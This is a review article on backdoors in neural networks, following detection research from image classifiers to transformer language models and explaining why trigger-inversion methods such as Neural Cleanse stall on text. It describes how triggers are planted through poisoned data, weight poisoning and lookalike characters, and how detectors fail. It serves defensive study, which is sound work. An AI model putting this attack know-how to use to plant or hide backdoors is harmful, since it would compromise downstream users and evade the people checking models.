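# Detecting backdoors in text models: how the research moved from image classifiers to transformer language models

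## What a backdoor is and what a detector can inspect

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker has trained into a neural network so that any input containing a chosen feature, the trigger, produces an output the attacker picked in advance, the target. On other inputs, the network does its ordinary job about as well as a clean network, so the backdoor stays hidden. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it, or download a finished model and adapt it to their own task, which gives an attacker the chance to insert a backdoor.

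Research on backdoors in neural networks began to grow quickly in 2017 with work on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of several categories. Within two years it had expanded to text, a different kind of input, and soon afterwards to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Some detection methods needed only small changes, while researchers had to rebuild others. Whether text models need their own line of research depends largely on what a detector can access and what it can do with it.

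### A stop sign and a film review

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the example that most later work cites. Their network sorted photographs of American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They included photographs of stop signs with a yellow square at the bottom, about the size of a Post-it note, in the training data and labelled them as speed limits. Training examples altered in this way are called poisoned data. The network learned from them to connect the square (the trigger) with the label "speed limit" (the target).

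The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the target, was 90.3%. Clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

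A backdoor is hard to notice because it barely changes a model's accuracy on clean inputs. Even a careful buyer who tests the model on held-out examples won't see the fault, because those examples don't contain the trigger. In the road-sign network, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% while accuracy on warning signs rose, so the average hides some of the change. But a buyer who checked each class would still have no clean version of the network to compare it with, and a drop of a few points on one class could have many other causes.

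In text, the trigger can be a string of characters inserted into the input. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, demonstrated this with classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Before the attack, the model assigned a 0.10% probability of being positive to a review that complained of a "lifeless movie about the most heinous man who ever lived". After the attack, with the meaningless string "cf" inserted, the probability was 100%. The trigger can also be an ordinary word. Omar (2023), in *Backdoor Learning for NLP*, a survey of backdoors in text, reproduces a case in which the word "screenplay" changed a scathing review's label from negative, at 91% confidence, to positive, at 95%.

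Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, used a fixed sentence as the trigger in film reviews and reached a success rate of about 95%. Their network was an LSTM, an older design that processes words one after another. They cite an earlier backdoor in a model that predicts the next word. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues showed that a backdoor in a published transformer could survive fine-tuning, the further training that a user gives a downloaded model. Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, tried character, word and sentence triggers on machine translation and sentiment analysis.

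Most studies of text backdoors report the same two measures as the road-sign work, as Omar found, though the definitions vary in ways that matter when comparing papers. The basic formula is simple:

attack success rate = triggered inputs classified as the target ÷ all triggered inputs

Kurita and colleagues calculate the attack's success rate only on inputs whose true label differs from the target, since a positive review that stays positive is no evidence that the trigger worked. They also ran their triggered reviews through a clean model, which misclassified 4.2% of them as the target label. An attack's success rate should be compared with this baseline, because a clean model would make some of the same errors. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the success rate was 100%, and the backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs was 93.1%, against 92.9% for the clean model. Chen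 and colleagues define normal behaviour differently, as the share of clean inputs on which the backdoored model and a clean model give the same label, whether or not that label is right.

All the triggers described so far are static: the same words, phrase or sentence turns up every time. A dynamic trigger is an abstract property of the text, such as its style or its grammar, so the wording changes from one input to the next. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIBE*, give examples of both. Putting "Fermat" into "I love the movie" is static. For a dynamic trigger based on syntax, the attacker rewrites "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Another triggered sentence would follow the same grammatical pattern and need not share a single telling word with this one. (Writers on images sometimes use "dynamic" for a patch that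 moves around the picture, which is a milder thing.)

### How a sentence becomes a label

Kurita and colleagues used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. It processes a review in a way typical of text classifiers.

The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. Dai and Chen's older network represented each word as 100 numbers, so a 50-word review entered it as a table with 50 rows and 100 columns.

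The table then goes through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, the model recalculates each token's numbers using those of the other tokens, so the row for "movie" comes out different after "lifeless" than after "delightful". Feed-forward layers in between transform each row separately. BERT places a special marker token at the start of every input, and Kurita and colleagues used the marker's final row to represent the whole review. A small last layer converts that row into a score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. Because attention mixes information from every position into the marker's row, one planted token can outweigh everything else in the review.

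An image doesn't need the first half of this process. Each pixel is already a number, its brightness, and the picture enters the network as a long list of these numbers. Raising one of them slightly still leaves a picture. Words can't be adjusted this way, because there is no word halfway between "movie" and "film". Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem by asking the reader to imagine "movie" + 0.5.

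This affects how detectors can use gradients. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in some number would change the output. In an image classifier, gradients can be calculated all the way back to the pixels, so a defender can work out which pixels to brighten to make a given label more likely. In a text model, they can be calculated only as far back as the embeddings, and an arbitrary list of numbers in that space will usually match no token. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient access to the input as a boon for methods that search for an unknown trigger in an image model. Such methods need adapting before they work on language.

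### What the defender has to work with

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean any of three tasks, which differ in what the defender can inspect. Zeng and colleagues sort the work on text by these tasks.

A defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned examples. This is relatively easy when the trigger is static, because the same trigger appears in many examples. Dai and Chen poisoned about 1% of a training set of 10,000 reviews, so roughly a hundred reviews contained the same sentence and had the same wrong label. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) describes a defense that searches the training set. It uses changes in the internal neurons of an LSTM to identify likely trigger words, then removes the poisoned examples from the training data. It doesn't need a second, trusted dataset.

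A defender running a deployed model may have no training data, only the inputs as they arrive. The defender must then decide whether a particular sentence contains a trigger, ideally before anyone acts on the model's answer. During an attack, the trigger is present in the input text and can be inspected. Until the attacker uses it, there is no trigger to find, so a week of clean traffic is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

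In the most restricted case, the defender has the finished model but no examples of the trigger, and does not know whether one exists. The defender can still examine the model's parameters and run it on any text. Zeng and colleagues assume a defender who maintains a model-sharing site and has full access to each uploaded model and a general collection of text, but no triggered inputs. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency that began work in 2020, also concentrated on this case. Reese and colleagues explain that it did so because organisations get models from vendors or open repositories, or adapt a large existing model, often without being able to see the original training data. Defenders in this position have two broad strategies. Weight analysis looks for signs of tampering in the parameters without running the model on any inputs. Trigger inversion searches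 for an input change that forces one particular output, to try to reconstruct the trigger.

The same error rate has different consequences in each of these three jobs. Wrongly discarding 5% of a training set is usually a nuisance. Wrongly blocking 5% of customers' messages is a serious fault, and wrongly rejecting 5% of models means discarding systems that may have been very expensive to train.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

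Backdoors and adversarial examples both involve altered inputs that make a network go wrong, but an attacker has to plant a backdoor, while an adversarial example exploits a network that nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples bugs in non-malicious models. To make one, the attacker takes a correctly classified photograph and finds a tiny change that causes the network to put it in another class.

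In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes backdoor poisoning from adversarial examples by what the attacker must control. An adversarial example requires control of the input when the model is used. Backdoor poisoning also requires control of training data, but it lets the attacker choose a trigger that works on many inputs instead of having to find a new weakness each time.

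A defence against adversarial examples would not necessarily stop backdoors. Gu and colleagues expected the backdoor threat to remain, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat them specially. In that narrow sense, a network that responds to a trigger such as a yellow square is working properly.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors of backdoored models give each model a suspicion score, and the defender sets a threshold above which a score raises the alarm. Take an invented collection of 100 models, 5 of them backdoored, and suppose that the defender flags the 14 with the highest scores:

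| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Clean | 10 | 85 | 95 |

The detector caught 4 of the 5 backdoored models (80%) and missed one, a false negative. It also flagged 10 of the 95 clean models (10.5%). These are false positives, and they make up 10 of its 14 alarms. Accuracy is misleading here because so few models are backdoored. The detector classifies 89 of the 100 models correctly, but labeling every model clean would get 95 right without detecting any backdoors.

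Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that flagging only the top 4 models catches 2 of the 5 backdoored ones and wrongly flags 2 clean ones, while catching all 5 requires flagging 36 models, 31 of them clean. The ROC curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. ROC-AUC is the area under this curve.

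The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. With 5 backdoored models and 95 clean ones, the example contains 5 × 95 = 475 such pairs. Suppose the backdoored models have 0, 2, 5, 9 and 31 clean models ranked above them, which fits the thresholds just described. The detector then puts 47 pairs in the wrong order and 428 in the right order, so its ROC-AUC is 428 ÷ 475, or about 0.90.

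A detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.90 can still raise ten false alarms for every four hits, because ROC-AUC takes no account of how rare backdoors are. In a collection with 50 backdoored and 50 clean models, the same detector at the same threshold would catch about 40 backdoored models and wrongly flag about 5 clean ones, so nearly nine alarms in ten would be correct. The ROC-AUC would still be 0.90. Anyone screening a public repository, where most models are hopefully clean, should expect a ratio of false alarms to hits closer to the first example.

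Counting false positives requires knowing which models are clean, which is not always obvious. Reese and colleagues report that many of the TrojAI teams' false alarms were ordinary classification errors that looked like the effect of a trigger, and that the teams had to build filters to remove them. Other alarms came from real weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A model trained without tampering can learn a shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker may be able to exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Flagging such a model is a mistake if the detector is meant to find tampering, but it may be correct if the detector is meant to judge whether the model is safe to use.

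## Why surveys began to treat text separately

The first reviews of backdoor research aimed to cover neural networks in general, but most of the available work was about images. Surveys of text began to appear in 2021. By 2025 some surveys covered only large language models, which are large transformers that can write text as well as classify it. The surveys' reasons for treating text separately vary considerably in strength.

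### From images to text to large language models

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, wrote what they call the first comprehensive survey of the field, and built it around image classification. They describe an attacker who chooses a trigger and a set of model parameters so as to make one sum as small as possible:

clean error + λ₁ × backdoor error + λ₂ × visibility

Clean error is 1 minus clean accuracy, and backdoor error is 1 minus the attack success rate. Visibility is the share of triggered images that a person or program could recognize as altered. The two λs are weights that the attacker sets. When λ₂ is zero, the attacker doesn't care whether anyone sees the trigger, as with the yellow square on the stop sign. A very large λ₂ makes the triggers too faint to notice.

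To explain defences, the same survey compares an attack to opening a lock with a key. The model must contain the lock, the input must contain the key, and the two must match, so a defender can remove the backdoor, remove the trigger or stop the two from matching. The survey describes four kinds of detection: filtering the training examples, filtering inputs at run time, reconstructing the trigger, and diagnosing the finished model, usually with a second model trained to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Li and colleagues say that their framework would extend easily to tasks such as speech recognition, but they left those out because there were many such tasks and few papers on them. The survey gives attacks on text one paragraph, and every benchmark dataset in its summary consists of images.

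*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) appeared around the same time as *Backdoor Learning* but has a wider scope, covering deep learning as a whole. It divides defences into four classes: blind removal, offline inspection, online inspection, and removal after the defender has found a backdoor.

In a paper about attacks, *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave an early and blunt statement that text needed its own detectors. They wrote that image detectors do not carry over directly to text because "the data and model structures differ significantly". They contrasted text and transformers with images and convolutional networks, which slide small filters across their input and were for years the standard design for images. Their argument rests on these differences in design, and they reported no trial of an image detector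 on a text model. In the same passage, they wrote more cautiously that the effectiveness of image detectors on modern language systems "remains to be explored".

Several of the same researchers then wrote a magazine review, *Backdoors Against Natural Language Processing* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2021). (Natural language processing means computer work on human language.) They chose text because language systems had spread into moderation, translation and question answering, and because triggers in text have to stay readable. They found only limited research on defence, which they split into two main approaches. One uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text, to spot words that make a sentence less fluent. The other trains a model to generate candidate triggers and tests whether they force one label. In their judgement, the perplexity approach works only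 against inserted words, while the generative approach can also recover a fixed trigger sentence. Neither works against a trigger sentence whose wording changes every time.

For that case, they suggest that the defender create sentences with the suspected type of trigger, feed them to the model, and check whether it gives most of them the same label. This works only if the defender guesses the type of trigger correctly, as the 2021 attack paper states.

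Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing*, believed that theirs was the first survey of text backdoors, although the magazine review carries an earlier date. They named the gap plainly. Images had numerous surveys and text had few, so newcomers found it hard to get started or to see where the research was going. Their detection methods fall into four groups:

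- methods that delete, replace or insert words and raise an alarm when some score changes by more than a threshold
- trigger inversion
- methods that use embeddings of whole examples to separate poisoned text from clean text
- a remainder that fits none of these

Three months later, Omar still reported that nobody had systematically reviewed both attacks and defences for text, or compared the existing ways of removing backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Natural Language Processing* (You) divided defences into trigger detection, trigger correction and model diagnosis. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used only two classes, sample inspection and model inspection. By then surveys of text existed, but Cheng and colleagues thought they gave too little space to large language models, to defences, and to the full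 range of language tasks.

The surveys of 2025 differ in scope. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) cover only attacks made during training by someone with full access to the model, and the defences against them. They explain that they focus on language models because these are used in medicine, finance and education. In *A survey of backdoor attacks and defences*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start with neural networks in general and then turn to large language models, bringing the two literatures together again. Image surveys have also continued. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) covers only vision and groups defences by the stage of development or use at which they act.

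### Different names for the same three jobs

The classifications are more alike than they appear, because most of them fit the three situations a defender can be in. The table shows the nearest match for each.

| Survey | Training data | Incoming inputs | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *Backdoor Learning* (images) | training-sample filtering | testing-sample filtering | trigger synthesis, model diagnosis |
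| Li and colleagues, magazine review (text) | no category | perplexity-based | generative-model-based |
| Sheng and colleagues (text) | embedding-based | mostly threshold-based | trigger inversion |
| You (text) | trigger detection | trigger detection, trigger correction | model diagnosis |
| Cheng and colleagues (text) | sample inspection | sample inspection | model inspection |

Someone who moves from images to text therefore meets familiar problems. Attackers also have similar powers in both fields. Omar observes that most work on text backdoors takes its assumptions about the attacker from the road-sign study. Any case for studying text separately has to rest on the methods and on the properties of text models that make the old methods fail.

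### Discrete, readable and meaningful

Most of the stated reasons concern text itself, regardless of the network that processes it. *Hidden Backdoors*, You, and Sheng and colleagues all start from the fact that text is discrete, which limits both attackers designing triggers and defenders searching for them.

Another reason is that readers notice changes to text. In the image survey's formula, an attacker can control visibility by limiting the distance between the original and altered pixels. Li and colleagues themselves say that this doesn't work for text, because changing a single word or character may leave a grammar or spelling mistake. The researcher You cites work on adversarial examples in which up to 90% of the altered texts lost their meaning, broke the grammar or stopped sounding natural, and thinks that backdoor triggers share some of the problem. Text researchers have had to find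 other measures, such as perplexity, counts of grammar errors, or panels of people who guess whether a human or a machine wrote a sentence. Sheng and colleagues warn that the panels are small and judge few sentences.

Yet visibility is a weaker reason than it seems, and *Hidden Backdoors* itself contains some of the best evidence against it. In one of its two attacks, Li and colleagues swapped a few letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". The word looks the same to a reader, but the model doesn't recognise it and replaces it with a marker for unknown text, which makes a strong trigger. In question answering, the attack succeeded about 91% of the time with 27 poisoned examples, on a model that had been trained on 92,024 clean ones.

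A spell checker would catch the lookalikes, so the other attack uses a language model to write a fluent extra sentence after each input. The sentence differs each time, and the victim model learns to respond to the faint signs of machine writing. In toxic comment detection, both attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time when 3% of the training data was poisoned.

A trigger's visibility also matters only if someone reads the text. Li and colleagues point out that large language models need more training data than people could review. A moderator might read a triggered comment after the model has let it pass, but by then the attack has worked. And image attackers don't always hide their triggers, as the sticker on the stop sign shows.

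A stronger reason to treat text separately is that adding a trigger can change what the text means. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign, so a network that classifies it as a speed limit sign has made a mistake. But if the attacker's edit turns a hostile review into a friendly one, the label "positive" is correct, and counting it as a successful attack inflates the success rate. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues make similarity between the clean and poisoned text a separate requirement. The same problem affects detection, because a phrase that flips the label isn't necessarily a trigger. For example, "a complete waste of time" should lead any competent model to label a review negative.

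### What the transformer explains

The other half of the claim in *Hidden Backdoors*, the appeal to model design, conflates the move to text with the arrival of the transformer, which happened at about the same time. According to You, researchers turned to text as language models developed, especially the transformer. That may be historically accurate, but Dai and Chen had planted their sentence trigger in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and You notes that recurrent networks were the usual targets before the transformer.

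Researchers kept using LSTMs afterwards. Sheng and colleagues summarise 22 attacks on text models and 17 defences, and five of the attacks and ten of the defences were tested on an LSTM. By late 2022, then, more than half of the listed defences had results on a network that isn't a transformer.

Some text classifiers are convolutional, like the classic image networks. Cheng and colleagues include one, TextCNN, among the language models that meet the basic conditions for a backdoor. Vision transformers, meanwhile, cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. So the kind of data and the kind of network vary independently. A detector that relies on a fixed vocabulary should be useful for an LSTM as well as for a transformer, and one that relies on attention layers might be useful for images.

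Sheng and colleagues' table supports the first half of this claim. It lists results on both LSTMs and transformers for two methods, T-Miner and PICCOLO. T-Miner is the generative approach from the magazine review, and PICCOLO searches for trigger words.

Pretraining is a better candidate for what sets recent language models apart. In this long first stage, a model learns from a huge general collection of text before anyone adapts it to a task. Sheng and colleagues note that attacks which tamper with the model directly, and so help the backdoor survive later fine-tuning, mostly target pretrained models and don't apply to some others, such as LSTMs. This difference comes from how people train and reuse models and has little to do with attention layers.

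### Downloaded models and extra stages of training

Nearly all surveys of text backdoors raise the practical concern that users get models from strangers. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets, is a typical source, according to both Sheng et al. and You.

In the magazine review, Li and colleagues describe attacks designed for this kind of reuse. The attacker links the trigger to a fixed row of numbers in the model's final output, rather than to a label, and a later classifier converts that row into a label. Triggered inputs all look the same at the last layer whatever the user trains the model to do, so the attacker doesn't need to know the user's task. These attacks tend to succeed less often, because success depends on choosing the numbers carefully.

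This serious threat also affects image models, so public sharing is a reason to inspect downloaded models of every kind. The magazine review reports that one group of researchers found the same attack persisting in pretrained image models. *Backdoor Learning*, which was about images, had already listed third-party datasets, training services and models as the three classic ways for a backdoor to get in. The 2025 vision survey also includes pretrained encoders, the reusable first part of an image model, among the targets that defences have to cover.

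The number of training stages gives text a somewhat stronger claim. Cheng and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker gets in, and distinguish four openings:

- a pretrained model that the user will fine-tune in full
- a pretrained model that the user will adapt more cheaply, by training only a small number of parameters
- the final training for one particular task
- large language models, with several openings of their own

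The attack routes that surveys list for large language models include in-context learning, where the model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and chain of thought, where it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Image models can also be fine-tuned, but a classifier whose only input is a picture has no prompt in which an attacker could place poisoned examples.

Cheng and colleagues found that defences had concentrated on text classification and neglected models that generate text. Of the 17 defences in Sheng and colleagues' table, 13 have results only for text classification. A text classifier with a few labels is about as similar to an image classifier as a language model can be, so for some years research on text defences mostly dealt with the models for which extra training stages mattered least.

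### Other kinds of data, and mixtures

Backdoors occur in many domains besides images and text. Li and colleagues list backdoors in networks that process graphs, three-dimensional scans and sound, as well as in malware detection and reinforcement learning. Omar adds computer-aided design and the classification of wireless signals.

Some of these arguably deserve separate treatment for the same reasons as text. Malware detectors examine programs, which are strings of discrete instructions, and a careless change may stop a program from running. That limit is at least as strict as the need for altered text to read well. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. An attacker can aim to cause a harmful action or a series of them, so a detector that tests for a forced label would need rethinking.

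The image survey said it left out other tasks because there were too few papers on them, and it described text as the most extensive field of backdoor research after image classification. Text probably got its own surveys partly because there was enough work to fill them. That is a good reason to write a survey, but it is weak evidence that detecting backdoors in text is a different kind of problem.

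Vision-language models, which take a picture and text together, don't fit neatly into either the image or the text literature. An attacker can put the trigger in the picture, the text, or both, so a detector that checks only one input may miss it. Cheng and colleagues' summary of benchmarks has a separate row for datasets that pair text with images, which lists five papers on attacks and two on defences.

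Some detection ideas have moved easily between images and text. STRIP, a method for images, checks each input as it arrives by overlaying other images on it. As *Backdoor Learning* explains, the predictions for a clean image vary with the overlay, while an image with a trigger tends to keep the same label. Sentences can't be overlaid this way, so the text version that You describes alters several copies of the incoming sentence in different ways and measures how much the predicted labels vary. As with images, little variation is the sign of a trigger.

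## Neural Cleanse, and why its search stalls on text

Researchers adapted STRIP from images to text by finding another way to disturb the input. Adapting trigger inversion, the search for an input change that forces one output, was much harder. Much of the later work on text starts from Neural Cleanse, a trigger inversion method for images, and from the ways it fails on words.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, assume a defender who has a trained image classifier and a set of correctly labelled clean images, but no image that contains the trigger. They also assume the attacker has infected only a minority of the classes. They treat a backdoor as a shortcut to the target class. Making a clean network classify every other road sign as "speed limit" should take a large change to each photograph, but in a backdoored network the attacker's small yellow square is enough. The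 smallest change that makes the network assign every image to the target class therefore can't be larger than the trigger, which the attacker has good reason to keep small.

### Searching for the smallest mask

The defender takes each class in turn and treats it as a possible target. For that class, the method looks for a pattern and a mask. The pattern is a full grid of pixel colours. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each position, which controls how strongly the pattern covers the image there:

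new pixel = (1 − mask) × old pixel + mask × pattern

The pattern leaves the image unchanged where the mask is 0 and replaces it where the mask is 1. Values in between blend the two, so with a mask value of 0.5, an old brightness of 0.2 and a pattern brightness of 1.0, the new brightness is 0.6. The same mask and pattern have to work on all the defender's images.

Wang and colleagues then look for the mask m and the pattern Δ that make the following sum as small as possible over the clean images:

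ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

Here x′ is an image with the pattern applied through the mask, f(x′) is the network's prediction, and y is the class under test. The first term, ℓ, is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It is about 4.6 when the network gives y a probability of 1%, and about 0.01 when the probability is 99%. The second term, |m|, is the sum of all the values in the mask, so a mask that fully covers a 4×4 square and nothing else has a size of 16.

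The weight λ controls how strongly the search penalizes large masks. If λ is too high, the search settles on a tiny mask that changes few predictions, and if it is too low, the mask ends up larger than it needs to be. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class y.

The search uses gradients to repeatedly adjust every number in the mask and pattern slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. To allow these small adjustments, each mask value can be anything between 0 and 1. Earlier attacks either replaced a pixel or left it alone, which would limit the mask to values of 0 and 1.

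### Flagging the odd class out

The search gives one mask for each class. Suppose that a network recognises the ten handwritten digits and that the masks have these sizes, which are invented:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 48 | 55 | 66 | 12 | 58 | 85 | 52 | 60 | 71 |

The mask for 4 looks suspiciously small. To turn that impression into a score, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical value lies from the middle of the group:

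1. The two middle sizes are 58 and 60, so the median is 59.
2. The distances from 59, in the order of the table, are 3, 11, 4, 7, 47, 1, 26, 7, 1 and 12. Their median is 7, and this is the median absolute deviation.
3. Multiplying 7 by the constant 1.4826 gives about 10.4. The constant makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution.
4. The anomaly score of a class is its distance from the median divided by this number. For the digit 4, that is 47 ÷ 10.4, or about 4.5.

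A class counts as infected if it scores above 2 and its mask is unusually small. The digit 1 has the next smallest mask and scores only 1.1. The digit 6 scores 2.5, but its mask is unusually large, so it doesn't count as infected.

A mean and standard deviation would work less well here than medians, which one extreme value hardly changes. The digit 4 would score about 2.4, because its own unusual size inflates the standard deviation the defender measures it against.

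The threshold of 2 comes from the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Wang and colleagues take a score above 3 to mean a probability of over 99.7% that the model is infected. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives a model that scores above 2 a 95% chance of having a backdoor. Neither probability follows from the score alone, because the chance also depends on how common backdoors are and how many classes the model has. A clean network with a thousand classes has a thousand chances to produce an unusual mask.

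### Six infected networks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. They infected four themselves, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image as the trigger. Of these four, one recognised digits, one recognised German road signs, and two recognised faces. The other two were face recognisers from another research group, which designed its triggers to strongly activate chosen neurons and made them cover 7% of the image.

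All six infected networks scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. Neural Cleanse also flagged some uninfected classes inside infected networks, 23 in a network that recognised 1,283 people and one in another. Wang and colleagues didn't consider this a serious problem. They reasoned that those classes were easier to reach than the rest, and when they retrained the networks to resist the extra masks too, accuracy fell by less than 1%.

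The researchers tested only six networks, but they also looked for conditions under which their method fails. In the road-sign network, which used 32×32-pixel images, they gradually enlarged the white square. Once it exceeded 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the infected class no longer stood out. In the network that recognized 1,283 faces, the method could still find triggers covering 39% of the image, because the masks for the clean classes were larger too. Detection also became very difficult when more than 8 of the road-sign network's 43 classes had their own trigger.

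The masks did not always resemble the attackers' triggers, because Neural Cleanse finds the smallest change that works, which may not be the change the attacker chose. For the digits, the original square had a size of 16 and the reconstruction a size of 12, in the same corner. For one of the neuron-targeting attacks, the original had a size of 3,481 and the reconstruction a size of 311, in a different part of the image.

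Total search time grows with the number of classes. In the network with 1,283 faces, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, for a total of 5.2 hours. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the suspicious ones and a random sample reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

Wang and colleagues put "generalization beyond the current vision domain" first among the limitations of their work. They expected their basic intuition, that an infected label is easier to reach, to hold for any kind of data. They thought the main difficulty would be describing the attack in the new domain and finding a way to measure how vulnerable each label is.

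### The same steps on a film review

A BERT classifier with the labels "positive" and "negative" is a fair test of that expectation. Suppose the defender has the model and 20 clean reviews, and wants to know whether some inserted text forces one of the labels. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues at Penn State (2025) name three obstacles to applying the image methods to language models: the input is discrete, the number of possible triggers is huge, and some words favour a label for legitimate reasons. Going through Neural Cleanse step by step reveals a few more.

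The formula that blends image and pattern doesn't work on text, because words can't be blended. Averaging BERT's token numbers wouldn't help, since they are only row numbers in a table of embeddings. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) point out in *PICCOLO* that the gradients stop at this table lookup, so the defender can't use them to choose which token to try next.

One fix is to optimise an embedding directly instead of searching over tokens. Each BERT embedding consists of 768 numbers that can be adjusted slightly, so the search runs just as it does on pixels. But it can find an embedding that changes the model's labels without matching any real word. Liu and colleagues describe a backdoored model whose trigger was the word "immensity". The search found an embedding that changed the label of all 20 test sentences. The closest real word was "lankan", which is unrelated to the trigger and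 changed the label of only a quarter of the sentences.

Years earlier, researchers studying what individual neurons respond to had found the same gap between optimised embeddings and real words. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), the optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

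Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, attribute this to training, which exposes a language model only to the embeddings of real tokens. These are a few isolated points in an enormous space, and the model's behaviour everywhere else is largely undefined. A search that can move freely through that space finds points that force the label even in clean models. When Shen and colleagues searched among weighted mixtures of all the token embeddings, without forcing the result towards a single token, the loss became extremely small for backdoored and clean models alike. This is a worse problem than an unreadable trigger, because detection depends on the infected model being easier to fool than the clean one, and here both are easy to fool.

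Rounding the result to the nearest token is also less reliable for some words than for others. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the related task of reconstructing a prompt from a language model's internal numbers. The words its search most often got wrong were among the most common in English, such as "the", "and" and "of", because their embeddings lie close together. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover because their embeddings lie further apart. If the same holds for triggers, a rare string like "cf" should be easier to reconstruct than a phrase of everyday words.

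Without gradients, the defender could simply try every token. With a vocabulary of about 30,000, there are about 30,000 to the power k possible triggers of k tokens, as Li and colleagues calculate. Suppose that a computer can classify 10,000 reviews a second and tests each candidate on 20 reviews:

| Tokens in the trigger | Candidates | Time for one target label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 1 minute |
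| 2 | 900 million | 3 weeks |
| 3 | 27 trillion | 1,700 years |

Even a single word can fall in the last row, since BERT splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". Larger vocabularies make the search harder in newer models. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which is about recovering a model's input from its output, notes that some vocabularies now exceed 100,000 tokens and describes brute force as impractical for anything longer than one token.

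Even if the defender has enough computing power, or the trigger is only one token long, the search for a word that forces "negative" will turn up "terrible", which any sentiment classifier should react to. Li and colleagues give "magnificent" as the example for "positive", and add that an attacker would be unlikely to choose such a word.

Their remedy is to begin with a blacklist of tokens to exclude from the search. They ran every token through FLAN-T5 small, a language model from Google, before fine-tuning it on film reviews, and excluded those that it already linked strongly with a label. At the thresholds they chose, this removed 3,088 positive tokens and 3,028 negative ones, together roughly a fifth of the vocabulary. A stricter threshold for the positive tokens would have removed 10,148. A longer blacklist is more likely to contain part of the real trigger. The blacklist also relies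 on the original model being clean, which a defender may not know.

The blacklist didn't catch everything either. Li and colleagues poisoned five copies of the model with the phrase "Tell me seriously." and the target "positive". They then ranked the remaining single tokens with a score that also penalised similarity to genuine positive reviews. The token "seriously" ranked between second and fifth in all five models, which is high for a vocabulary of that size, but never first. The tokens around it included "relief", "honest" and "thankfully".

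### What counts as a small change of words

Neural Cleanse needs the size of the change both to guide its search and to compare the classes afterwards. A sentence offers several possible measures, none of which does the job of the mask:

- The number of inserted words is easy to count, but "cf" and "terrible" are both one word long, so an infected class and a clean one can easily tie.
- Distance between embeddings works when one word replaces another. An inserted trigger replaces nothing, so there is no original embedding to measure from.
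- Perplexity would hardly register "Tell me seriously", which is fairly ordinary English, and a trigger can be odd without being long.

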